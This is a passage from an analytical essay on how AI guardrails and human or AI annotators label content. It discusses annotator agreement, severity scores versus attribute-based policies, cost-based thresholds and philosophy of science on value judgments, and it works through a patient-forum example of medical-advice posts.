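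The results from the four invented rules may not hold elsewhere. The researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were more common than they would be on a real service. All the labelers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and lived in the United States or Canada. The models were small and are now old, and they couldn't take a written policy as input, as current guardrails can. A newer model might lose less accuracy, but one trained on labels that overstate violations would probably still flag too much.

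### Where agreement between labelers comes from

Vendors often cite agreement among their labelers as evidence that the labels are sound. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) show how much agreement depends on the instructions in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

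| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their personal opinion, and much the same posts divided both groups. Only the detailed guidelines produced high agreement. Röttger and colleagues call such guidelines prescriptive and recommend them to anyone who wants a model to apply one belief consistently. A high kappa therefore doesn't show that labelers were simply perceiving what was in the posts, since they may have learned to apply someone's policy well.

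Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" to mean asking for personal beliefs, while Balagopalan and colleagues use it to mean asking whether a feature is present. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that even the question about criteria for hate speech is descriptive in their sense, because it doesn't ask whether anyone has violated a content policy. If they are right, detailed guidelines could make labelers agree with one another and still leave their labels harsher than if they had been asked to judge whether the content violated a policy.

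*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labelers record which guideline they applied as well as the label they chose. Most datasets don't keep this information. If they did, an operator that rejected one guideline could at least find the labels that depended on it.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to tell apart the different causes of disagreement. They used 350 conversations between people and chatbots, each rated for safety by 123 people. For each rater, they trained a simple model to predict the person's verdicts from features of the conversation, then compared the rules the models had learned.

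Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, when the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Others understood the task but filled a gap in the policy in their own way, for example by treating a change of subject as unsafe because the chatbot hadn't challenged the user. Better instructions could correct the misunderstanding, and a clearer policy could settle whether changing the subject is enough.

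Raters also differed by age and education. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly and then changed the subject, millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters called it unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age or education caused these differences. A majority vote would hide them, and its result would depend on whom the vendor had recruited.

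Judgments of harm also vary by country, more for some subjects than for others. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey of eight countries in which views on the harm of sexually explicit language varied strongly, while people in all eight considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful.

Some recent projects therefore include the place in the question. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test set covering several countries, had labelers judge whether a response encourages harm or illegal acts within the local legal and social context. *TWGuard* (2026), a guardrail for Taiwan, had labelers sort prompts into those the system should block and sensitive ones the chatbot could handle by itself. These labels, like "illegal under French law", depend on one place's law or policy.

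### When AI models do the labeling

Human labels are expensive. Balagopalan and colleagues paid almost $24,000 for labels on four simple rules. Developers also can't collect normative labels for a policy that nobody has written yet. *Granite Guardian* (2024) still used labels from three people for each sample in part of its training data. Many guardrail developers now have AI models do most of the labeling, as *YuFeng-XGuard* did for 2.8 million examples.

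Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, describe one such process at Ant Group, which began with 1.9 million samples from existing datasets:

1. The language model GLM-5.1 labeled each sample with the user's intent, a risk category and a safety verdict.
2. If the verdict matched the dataset's original label, the developers kept the sample.
3. If it didn't match, GLM-5.1 judged the sample three more times.
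4. If all three attempts supported the new label, experts checked it. If the attempts disagreed, the sample became "Borderline".

Experts therefore saw only samples on which the model consistently contradicted the old label. Nobody checked whether the model and the old label were both wrong when they agreed. The "Borderline" label, like Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, marks samples on which model outputs conflicted, not ones on which people disagreed.

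This process also collects facts and a verdict together, so it produces no separate description that a different policy could use. *FlexGuard* (2026) ties the two even more closely. An AI judge gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100. The developers then adjust scores that conflict with the safe or unsafe label in the source dataset, so what looks like a measurement of severity also depends on someone's earlier verdict.

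It is unknown whether AI labelers find more violations when they report features than when they apply a rule, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In Nunes and colleagues' experiments, the models considered both the wording and the purpose of a rule, as people did. This held for new examples that couldn't have been in the training data, so the models weren't just repeating published answers. If attention to a rule's purpose makes verdicts differ from factual reports, AI labelers may well show a similar gap.

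Across repeated answers to the same question, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o varied about half as much as people did, even after the researchers adjusted the models' randomness to match. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports the practical effect in a working moderation system, where a second or third AI labeler often repeats the first one's answer, so a majority vote among them adds little. The system accepts the AI's label when the model is highly confident and otherwise asks a person.

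Models still disagree with each other. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label the same text about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10 to 20% of it. A vendor that uses one model as its labeler gets consistent labels, but another model would have labeled some of the text differently.

People and automated labelers also disagree about which prompts are harmful. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, a popular training set. The students wrote down what the user seemed to want and then judged whether the prompt was harmful. They reversed 27.5% of the original labels, changing 15.2% of all the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Because the disagreements ran in both directions, making the original labeling stricter or more lenient could not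 resolve them all. The students' labels aren't a firm standard either, since the students agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.55).

An AI labeler's leniency may also depend on its prompt. *GMP* (2026), a test of AI moderators, tells the model to treat content as safe "unless it clearly violates a specific rule listed as FORBIDDEN". People seemed to give this benefit of the doubt without being told to. A vendor that leaves out that instruction, or writes "if in doubt, flag", could get different labels from the same model under the same policy.

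### The experiment nobody has run on AI labelers

The study of current models closest to this question is *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications or records but different backgrounds, in six areas including hiring and content moderation. They asked six models what was likely to happen to the two people and, separately, what should happen. Each model's score was the share of "should" answers that treated both people equally minus the share of "likely" answers that did.

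Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.55, because it often predicted unequal treatment but recommended equal treatment. GPT-5.5 scored -0.14, and in content moderation it mostly gave equal answers to both questions. Removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt shifted a model's average by up to 0.46.

So the kind of question can change an AI model's answer, and models differ in how much. But a question about what "is likely" calls for a prediction of other people's decisions, not a description of the item. A model can predict that a moderator will punish one user more harshly, and recommend treating both the same, without changing how it classifies what either user posted. The study therefore can't show whether a model would find fewer threats in a comment after being told that threats were banned.

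Someone could test this by repeating the four-rule experiment with the models that now label guardrail data. One set of prompts would ask only about features, a second would give the rule and ask for a verdict, and a third would give the rule but ask only about features. Comparing the first and third sets would show whether knowing the rule changes the description. The items should include real posts under real policies, and people should label the same posts so their answers can be compared with the models'. Each model would need several wordings of each question, because a single word can matter so much.

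The experiment could also test the two interpretations by varying the consequences of a flag. Some prompts would say that a flag only adds the item to a log, and others that it bans the user. If the gap grew with the penalty and vanished when both kinds of mistake were equally bad, leniency would be the better explanation, and an operator could correct for it with a threshold. If the gap remained, and the items whose features looked worst were not the ones that most clearly broke the rule, no threshold on those features would reproduce the verdicts.

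## Can one description or score serve many policies?

An accurate description can leave out something a policy depends on. We can check for this by logic alone, before asking who wrote the description or how carefully.

### When a description is enough

Let d be any way of describing items, such as a severity score or a list of attributes. The description d serves a policy P if any two items with the same description get the same verdict:

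if d(x) = d(y), then V(x, P) = V(y, P)

When this holds, someone can write a table with one verdict for each possible description, and that table is the function g in the separation claim. Otherwise, every such table gets some items wrong. Suppose 100 posts on the hospital forum share the description "Medicine, 0.70", and 60 give advice while 40 report the writer's own experience. The operator then makes at least 40 mistakes at any threshold.

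Recording several attributes can serve more policies than a single score. Suppose a vendor records whether each post names a prescription drug, whether it tells the reader what to do, and whether it offers something for sale. Three yes/no attributes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of post. A policy either flags or passes each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible policies, and the three attributes serve all of them.

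A five-step severity score with a threshold allows only six policies: flagging everything, steps 2 to 5, steps 3 to 5, steps 4 and 5, step 5 alone, or nothing. These policies are nested, because each one flags everything that the more lenient ones flag. Even a score that gave each of the eight kinds of post its own level would, with a threshold, allow only nine of the 256 possible policies. The operator could ignore the order and write a separate verdict for each level, but the number would then be a code for the kind of post, not a measure of severity.

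Thresholds on a single score can serve a group of policies only if the policies are nested, meaning that for any two of them, one flags everything the other flags. If they are nested, the number of policies that flag each item always works as the score. So a severity score suits operators who agree on which items are worse and disagree only on where to set the threshold.

### Two policies that no score can serve

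Many real disagreements are about which items are worse. PolicyShiftBench, the test set in *PolicyShiftGuard*, combines one policy from each of seven risk categories, such as nudity and violence. The table shows two possible combinations, assuming neither image breaks a policy in the other five categories.

| Image | Medical nudity policy with general violence policy | Family nudity policy with permissive violence policy |
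|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook photo showing genitals | Pass | Block |
| Amateur photo of a bloody street beating | Block | Pass |

The first combination needs a score that ranks the beating above the textbook photo, and the second needs the opposite ranking. No number can do both, however carefully someone measures it. (The beating must not expose any internal organs, because the family policy blocks those too, under nudity.)

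Separate scores for nudity and violence would solve this case, but the same problem appears within a single category. The benchmark's policy for lingerie shops allows product photos of bondage equipment and blocks exposed genitals even in medical images, while its medical policy blocks the bondage photos and allows the medical images. One cultural policy, for halal and kosher communities, blocks pork and allows beef, and another, for Hindu communities, does the opposite.

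Researchers wrote those policies for a test, but people in different countries also rank harms differently. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful post. Respondents said how large a fine each kind deserved and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. No two countries had the same ranking. In the United States, where 1 is the most severe rank, the median rank was 23 for violent content and 32 for sexual content. In Egypt, the medians were 43 and 21.5. A platform that wanted to remove whichever kind its users consider more severe first would need a different score in each country.

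Each kind of post got only about 100 ratings per country, so the exact ranks are uncertain. The countries agreed more about the most and least severe posts than about those in between. A shared score might therefore work for the extremes, but operators mostly need help with posts of moderate severity.

### How well one score handles three levels of strictness

FlexGuard, a guardrail from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and ByteDance, uses a single severity score. *FlexGuard*, published in February 2026, also presents FlexBench, a test set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses. Each item belongs to one of five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. A strict policy allows only benign items, a moderate one also allows low-risk items, and a loose one allows everything up to moderate risk.

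The developers tested guardrails that return "safe" or "unsafe", choosing a separate threshold for each level of strictness. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, a relative drop of 19.2%. The developers highlight this figure, but the F1 of another guardrail, WildGuard, fell by about 25%, from 78.8 to 59.2.

Part of these drops occurs because F1 falls when violations are rarer, even if a guardrail's error rates stay the same. Half the items violate the strict policy, but only a quarter violate the loose one. A guardrail that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of other items under both policies would have an F1 of 0.82 under the strict policy and 0.71 under the loose one, a drop of 13%.

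Some thresholds were also useless. On responses, WildGuard's thresholds gave it scores of 66.67 under the strict policy and 54.55 under the moderate one, exactly what a guardrail gets by flagging every item. With its ordinary verdicts instead, it scored 77.5 under the moderate policy. The comparison with general models such as GPT-5 has a different problem. The developers gave these models written instructions for each level of strictness, but the published instructions for judging prompts are the same for the strict and moderate levels.

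FlexGuard did better on prompts, with F1 of 84.0, 83.1 and 78.3 under the strict, moderate and loose policies. This is good evidence that one score can serve three nested policies. FlexBench contains no policies that rank harms differently, so the result doesn't show whether one score could serve those too. To illustrate why strictness matters, the developers note that X allows consensually produced adult content if users label it properly, while some Reddit communities require posts suitable for a general audience. These policies differ in more than strictness, because X's rule depends on consent and labeling, which a severity score doesn't record.

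The five tiers are also less reliable than the F1 figures suggest. An AI model proposed a category and tier for each item, which people then checked and corrected. The AI and human labels agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. The paper gives the same two figures for a separate check in which people labeled 1,000 training items from scratch, so it is unclear whether these are two measurements or one. On those 1,000 items, the AI's scores and the human tiers had a rank correlation of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses. People and the model therefore agreed fairly well about which items were worse, but less well about which tier an item belonged in. Since the tiers determine the correct verdicts, a one-tier disagreement can reverse a verdict.

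### How an earlier verdict gets into the score

The developers trained FlexGuard on items from two public datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, which already had safe or unsafe labels. They produced a score for each item in three steps:

1. An AI judge read the item and gave it a raw score from 0 to 100, following a written rubric.
2. The developers looked up the label in the source dataset.
3. They squeezed the raw score into the range 0 to 40 if the label was safe, and 40 to 100 if it was unsafe.

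If the raw score is r, the final score is

0.4r for an item labeled safe, and 40 + 0.6r for an item labeled unsafe.

A raw score of 70 therefore becomes 28 or 82, depending on the item's old label. The AI judge gave both items the same severity score, so the 54-point difference comes entirely from the labels. The developers introduced this step, which they call calibration, to correct the occasional score that contradicted its label, but the formula changes nearly every score.

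The developers suggest thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three levels of strictness. At 40, the training scores flag exactly the items that the source datasets labeled unsafe, apart from any safe item with a raw score of 100. At any other threshold, an operator can't flag an item labeled safe while passing one labeled unsafe, because the unsafe item's score is always higher or, at the extreme, equal. The source datasets' policy therefore determines the order of the scores, which a threshold can't change. FlexGuard learned to reproduce these scores, though its own scores on new items will vary more.

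This matters because the old labels are open to dispute, as Ferrao and colleagues found when students relabeled difficult prompts from WildGuardMix.

The developers can reply that the old labels contain useful information about severity. After calibration, the AI judge's agreement with people rose from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on responses. An operator whose views resemble the human annotators' may well prefer the calibrated score, but one with different views would be better off getting the raw score and the old label separately, so that it could ignore the label.

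The raw score also depends partly on policy. For prompts, the rubric reserves scores above 80 for cases such as an "explicit policy-violating request", with refusal as the recommended response. It lists using a VPN to get around restrictions as a sign of illegal behavior, though whether this is illegal depends on the country. The developers acknowledge that definitions of harm and strictness are "inherently normative" and advise operators to check the thresholds against their own policies.

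The scores also look more precise than they are. In the paper's example, FlexGuard scores a response describing torture at 94. Its written reasoning adds 14 points to a base of 80, but the rubric has bases of 70 and 90 and none of 80.

### Building labels from attributes

PolicyShiftBench, published in July 2026, records a set of attributes for each image instead of a single score. Each of its seven risk categories has defined attributes, such as a visible license plate, a tattoo or a medical setting. Three AI models marked every attribute yes or no for every image, and the majority answers formed the image's record. A short program for each policy then computed the verdict from that record.

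For example, the policy for wellness apps and children's channels blocks an image if it shows

hard drugs OR cannabis OR tobacco OR alcohol OR (medical drugs AND NOT a laboratory or educational setting).

The policy for online pharmacies blocks hard drugs and any act of consumption, so it allows a photo of a lisinopril bottle on a kitchen table. The wellness app's policy blocks the same photo. The models describe the photo once for both policies, and anyone who disagrees with a verdict can find the attribute or the line of the rule that caused it. An image fails overall if it breaks the chosen policy in any of the seven categories.

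The same attributes can serve opposite policies. A privacy policy for social media blocks images of identity documents and bank cards, while another, for a bank's identity checks, blocks every image that shows neither. The general violence policy allows real violence in combat sports, but the school policy blocks images of combat sports. Here the developers have successfully separated what an image shows from what an operator forbids.

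The three models made 475,569 decisions on 8,973 images, or 53 per image, and were unanimous on 97.5% of the decisions. That rate doesn't show that the models are good at hard cases, because most attributes are absent from most images. All three can easily agree, for example, that a holiday snapshot has no crack pipe, scam text or terrorist flag. The models split on the remaining 2.5%, or about 1.3 decisions per image. The developers don't report agreement for each attribute, so we can't tell whether the splits are mostly about license plates or about hate speech.

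People also checked the results. Without seeing the official answer, they matched it on 88% of items in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other. When they saw it, they judged 95% of the items reasonable. The 95% figure is a weaker test, since people who see an answer may accept it too readily.

### Which attributes are plain?

The developers define an attribute as "an observable image fact, not a moderation decision". By the earlier test, an attribute is plain if people who disagree about what to forbid can still agree on whether it is present. Some of the benchmark's attributes pass this test easily, but others seem to contain most of a policy.

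| Attribute | What the definition covers | What an annotator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| License plate | A plate with at least partly legible characters | How legible is legible enough |
| Pork | Visible pork, including ham and sausages | Which animal the meat came from |
| Artistic context | A recognized work of art, usually with aesthetic or historical value | What counts as art, and who has to recognize it |
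| Knockoff | An imitation of a brand that someone meant to deceive buyers | What the maker intended |
| Animal cruelty or slaughter | Killing, slaughtering or abusing animals | Which treatment of animals is abuse |
| Hate speech in text | Racial, gender or religious discrimination or hate speech | Nearly everything that a hate speech policy would decide |

An attribute can be hard to detect even when people agree on what it means. Muslims, Hindus and atheists can agree on what pork is, but none of them can tell from a photo whether a sausage is pork or chicken. Annotators may find the hate speech attribute easy to label, but only by applying their own idea of hate speech. Every text policy in the benchmark blocks whatever the annotators call hate speech, so an operator with a different definition can't express it.

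Another attribute, "cultural taboo act," breaks the formal condition within the benchmark. It covers wearing shoes on a tatami mat, passing an object with the left hand, and several other behaviors. The written policy for traditional Japanese settings mentions shoes on tatami, and the one for Hindu communities mentions the left hand and the soles of the feet. Since the programs for both policies use the same attribute, the Hindu one also blocks a photo of someone wearing shoes on a tatami mat. Splitting the attribute into separate acts would fix this. The animal attribute has a similar flaw, because a cooking site can't allow butchery while banning cruelty.

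Splitting attributes adds annotation work, because someone has to annotate each new attribute on every image. Each new yes/no attribute also doubles the number of possible descriptions. With 53 attributes there are already about nine quadrillion, though nobody has to list them all.

The annotators didn't see the policies, which should have kept them from slanting their answers toward a verdict. But they knew they were doing safety analysis, because the prompt gave them that role and named the risk category. The same people chose the attributes and wrote every rule as a formula over them, so the attributes were bound to be sufficient for the official labels. A better test would take policies from operators who had never seen the list of attributes and count how many of those policies the list could express. Guardrails that read an image and a written policy together don't need such a list,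 and the benchmark's main purpose is to test whether these guardrails change their verdicts when the policy changes.

### Turning costs into a threshold

Even if a vendor and an operator agree on what counts as a violation, they still have to decide how probable a violation must be before the guardrail flags an item. Let p be the probability of harm, meaning here the probability that the item violates the policy. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Assume that correct verdicts have zero cost.

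If the guardrail flags the item, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it passes the item, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and rearranging gives

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Two operators can accept the same probability and still act differently. Suppose the lisinopril post has a 0.70 probability of violating the rules on a children's app and the same probability on a hospital forum. The app's operator thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10 and it flags the post. The forum's operator worries more about silencing patients and thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so its threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 and it allows the post.

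We can also use the formula to work out what an existing threshold implies. Wang and Li offer settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If their scores are true probabilities, an operator who chooses 0.3 is treating a miss as 7/3 times as bad as a false alarm. Choosing 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad, and choosing 0.7 treats a miss as 3/7 as bad as a false alarm. An operator who leaves the setting unchanged also accepts one of these ratios, perhaps without knowing it.

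Human review adds a third choice. If a reviewer always gets the answer right and costs R per item, review is worthwhile when R is less than the expected cost of flagging the item and less than the expected cost of passing it. If both errors cost 10 and a review costs 2, the operator should send items with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 to a reviewer, which is one reason to use two thresholds.

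The formula assumes that all misses are equally bad, but passing bomb instructions is worse than passing a rude joke. An operator can set a different threshold for each category, but it then has to measure how much worse one miss is than another. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, Americans who answered in money rated child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as severe as clickbait. On a five-point scale of how upsetting the posts were, the ratio was only 1.88. Suppose a false alarm is as bad as missing one clickbait post. The threshold for child exploitation imagery would then be about 0.06 using the first ratio and 0.35 using the second, so changing only the survey question would make the guardrail much more lenient.

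The formula also needs p to be a real probability, so that about 70% of items with a score of 0.70 are violations. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guardrails for text and images. One gives only a label, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points, which a simple adjustment cut to 1.5. The other writes out its reasoning first, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, so an operator's choice of threshold between those values would change few of its decisions. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

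### Can a vendor report probabilities and leave the costs to others?

The formula suggests that the vendor can supply p and the operator can supply the costs. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can separate their work from policy in this way.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't do their work without making ethical judgments, because that work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

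Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists could just report the probability of a hypothesis. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must also have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended the objection in 1956, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave decisions to the people who face them. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and being wrong has different consequences in each. How sure we need to be that a batch of polio vaccine is safe depends on whether we plan to give it to children or to animals, and the scientist who tests the batch may not know which. A vendor with thousands of customers is in the same position. Contrary to Rudner's answer, being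 70% confident of something doesn't seem to require also deciding to accept that one is 70% confident.

Computer scientists have since proved results that support Jeffrey's side. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduces a predictor that is trained once and then adjusted for many loss functions, which are formulas for how bad each error is. After a simple adjustment for each loss function, the predictor does almost as well as the best model for that loss in a chosen comparison group. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) gives the simplest case, in which both kinds of error are equally bad and the adjustment is to act if the probability exceeds 1/2, as in the formula above. In practice, as *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) explains, a decision-maker can choose the loss function after training, without retraining. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan,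 Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to many loss functions on many tasks and shows that, under mild assumptions, this can require no more data, statistically speaking, than a single loss on a single task.

An omnipredictor still needs a fixed outcome to predict. If the outcome is "breaks the hospital forum's guidelines", operators can disagree about how bad each kind of error is and still share one predictor. But whether a post breaks Roblox's rules is a different outcome. Omniprediction lets vendors usefully separate estimating probabilities from weighing errors, but only after someone has defined the violation.

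Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists have to weigh errors long before they report a probability. One of her examples was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers on three occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumors. Counting borderline slides as tumors risks overstating the danger of dioxin, while not counting them risks understating it. Either choice changes the data behind the final probability. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the view that science should be value-free seems to have become less common among philosophers since 2000.

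Guardrail developers face the same choice with borderline items. FlexGuard's rubric for prompts tells the AI judge to "prefer conservative judgment" when the wording is ambiguous, by choosing the higher risk level. PolicyShiftBench also calls its rule conservative, but it treats an attribute as absent if the annotators can't settle whether it is present. For an attribute such as hard drugs, this would make the benchmark more lenient, though the rule never applied because three yes/no votes always produce a majority. An operator can't undo FlexGuard's choice with a threshold, because a score of 65 could come from a clear case or from an ambiguous one that the judge rounded up.

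A follower of Jeffrey could answer that annotators should report their uncertainty about each borderline item instead of rounding it to yes or no. PolicyShiftBench's annotators did rate their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low, but the rules use only the yes or no that won the vote. Reporting uncertainty would help, but developers would still have to decide which attributes to ask about and when to stop checking.

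Many users also need something simpler than a probability. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by appealing to the form in which they have to communicate their results. A guardrail that reports severity as low, medium or high raises a similar difficulty. When an item falls between two levels, the vendor has to choose one, and the better choice depends on which error would be worse for an operator the vendor may never meet.

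Benchmarks also involve such judgments. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict how people's lives would turn out, in which the models did poorly. Concluding too quickly that lives are unpredictable could deprive people of useful help, while concluding the opposite could lead governments to waste money on bad algorithms. Concluding from FlexBench's results that one score is good enough for every operator carries a similar risk.

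### Assessing risk and managing it

US agencies faced this problem with toxic chemicals. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessors identify the hazard, work out how the harm varies with the dose, estimate how much of the substance people are exposed to, and combine these into a description of the risk. Risk managers choose what to do about it, in light of costs, law and politics. With guardrails, the vendor would assess the risk and the operator would choose how to respond.

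The council wanted agencies to keep the two activities conceptually distinct, but it didn't recommend giving them to separate organizations. It also recognized that assessors have to make assumptions where the science is incomplete, for example when they use the effects of high doses on animals to estimate the effects of low doses on people. Some of these choices involve policy, so the council recommended writing guidelines for them in advance. A guardrail vendor could do the same by publishing how its annotators treat ambiguous items and which old labels its scores depend on, so that operators at least know which choices they are accepting.

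The council revised this view in *Understanding Risk* (1996), arguing that describing a risk should start from the decision people have to make. Those with a stake in that decision should help choose what the experts study. Analysis and discussion should then continue together, each informing the other, rather than experts just handing over a summary once their analysis is complete.

A vendor that followed this advice would talk to operators before choosing its attributes. The hospital forum's operators could explain that they need an attribute to distinguish advice from personal experience. But a vendor can consult only the operators it knows about. If a later customer needs a distinction that nobody recorded, the vendor will have to describe the original items again.

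## Does it matter whether the policy is a rule or a standard?

The wording of a policy partly determines how much a guardrail has to judge. A policy that is close to a rule, such as "No posts that name a prescription drug", requires little more than recognizing drug names. Under a standard, such as "No dangerous medical advice", the guardrail has to decide how much risk is too much, and for whom, because the operator specified neither.

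### Content before or after people act

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether a law gets its content before or after people act. A law's level of detail is a separate question. "Drive under 55" is a simple rule, and a table of speed limits for every type of vehicle, road and weather is a complicated one.

Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the right answers in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to work out what they may do, and a court later has to work out what they should have done. The cheaper choice therefore depends on how often the same kind of case comes up. Suppose a rule costs $20,000 to write and 10 cents to apply, and a standard costs $1,000 to write and $2 to apply. After n decisions, the totals are

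20,000 + 0.10n for the rule, and 1,000 + 2n for the standard,

so the rule is cheaper after 10,000 decisions. If cases are rare or differ too much for one answer to cover many of them, the standard is cheaper.

This seems to favor rules for guardrails, which make huge numbers of decisions, though a language model may cost almost the same to run on either kind of policy. If applying the standard cost only a tenth of a cent more than applying the rule, the rule would have to be applied 19 million times to recover the extra cost of writing it. But Kaplow also counted the costs to people who have to obey. Even if the guardrail costs little to run, members of a forum must still guess what "dangerous" means before they post.

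### Vehicles in the park

Other legal scholars put more weight on how predictable decisions are and how well they fit the case. In a 1992 article on the U.S. Supreme Court, Kathleen Sullivan wrote that a rule binds the decision maker to respond in a fixed way to certain facts, while a standard lets the decision maker apply the underlying principle directly to the case. Rules make decisions more predictable, but standards make it easier to fit a decision to unusual circumstances.

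Pierre Schlag argued in 1985 that the arguments for rules and for standards come in matching pairs, so they rarely settle which to choose. For example, a clear limit helps honest people plan, but it also helps dishonest people go right up to the limit. A forum that publishes an exact definition of spam has the same problem.

Frederick Schauer explained that a rule replaces its purpose with a generalization that is only roughly accurate, so it covers some cases outside its purpose and misses others within it. A restaurant that bans dogs to keep out unruly pets turns away a guide dog but admits an unruly monkey. Schauer thought that following a rule means accepting some results like these, because someone who departs from the rule whenever it conflicts with its purpose is applying the purpose instead.

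The best-known dispute about applying rules concerns an imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the ban has a settled core, where it plainly covers cars, and a "penumbra", where it might or might not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. In the penumbra, the wording doesn't settle the case, so a judge has to choose.

Lon Fuller replied that even the core of a rule's meaning depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban on vehicles would stop local patriots from mounting a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another settles down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. A perfect sleep detector would catch only the first man, though the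 law was presumably aimed at people like the second.

Schauer later defended Hart on this point, arguing that the truck is still a vehicle, so the ban covers it, and that whether officials should make an exception is a different question. An operator faces the same choice between wording and purpose. If the operator doesn't specify which the guardrail should follow when they conflict, the result will depend on the guardrail's training.

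When a policy is a rule with observable conditions and an item clearly falls under it, reaching a verdict mostly means finding facts. Someone could record those facts without seeing the policy, if they knew which ones to record. When the policy is a standard, whoever applies it also decides part of what is forbidden. If a guardrail is set to block "dangerous medical advice", for example, its verdicts partly determine the policy, even if the operator wrote every word of it.

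### "Dangerous medical advice" in three drafts

Suppose a patient forum starts with that standard and receives these six posts:

- Blood pressure: "If 10 mg of lisinopril does nothing after two weeks, go up to 20."
- Pregnancy: "If you find out you're pregnant, stop taking lisinopril and call your doctor today."
- Chest pain: "You don't need a hospital for chest pain. Chew some garlic and lie down."
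- Insulin: "Everyone I know who quit insulin feels better than ever."
- Genetic diabetes: "Doctors found my son has a rare genetic diabetes. They moved him from insulin to tablets and he's much better."
- Bleach: "Gargle with bleach if you have a sore throat."

The operator wants to keep the pregnancy post, which agrees with the drug's official warning, and the genetic diabetes post, which describes a real treatment. It wants to remove the other four. Under the original standard, the guardrail has to decide what counts as advice, as medical and as dangerous.

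The operator's first draft is "Remove posts that tell readers to do something that could seriously harm their health." Whether a post tells readers to do something is now mostly a factual question. The insulin post stays up because it only reports how some people feel, though a guardrail might have treated it as advice under the original wording. The guardrail still has to judge harm. Doctors often raise lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg, but the higher dose could hurt someone with failing kidneys. Whether the blood pressure post stays up therefore depends on which readers the guardrail takes into account and how much risk it allows.

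The second draft is "Remove posts that tell readers to start, stop or change the dose of a prescription drug." A post no longer has to be dangerous to be removed, so the blood pressure post clearly breaks the rule. The pregnancy post also breaks it, even though that post could protect a baby. The chest pain and bleach posts pass because neither mentions a prescription drug. Whoever applies the rule must still judge what counts as telling readers to do something, and which country's list of prescription drugs applies. Melatonin, for example, needs a prescription in Britain but not in the United States.

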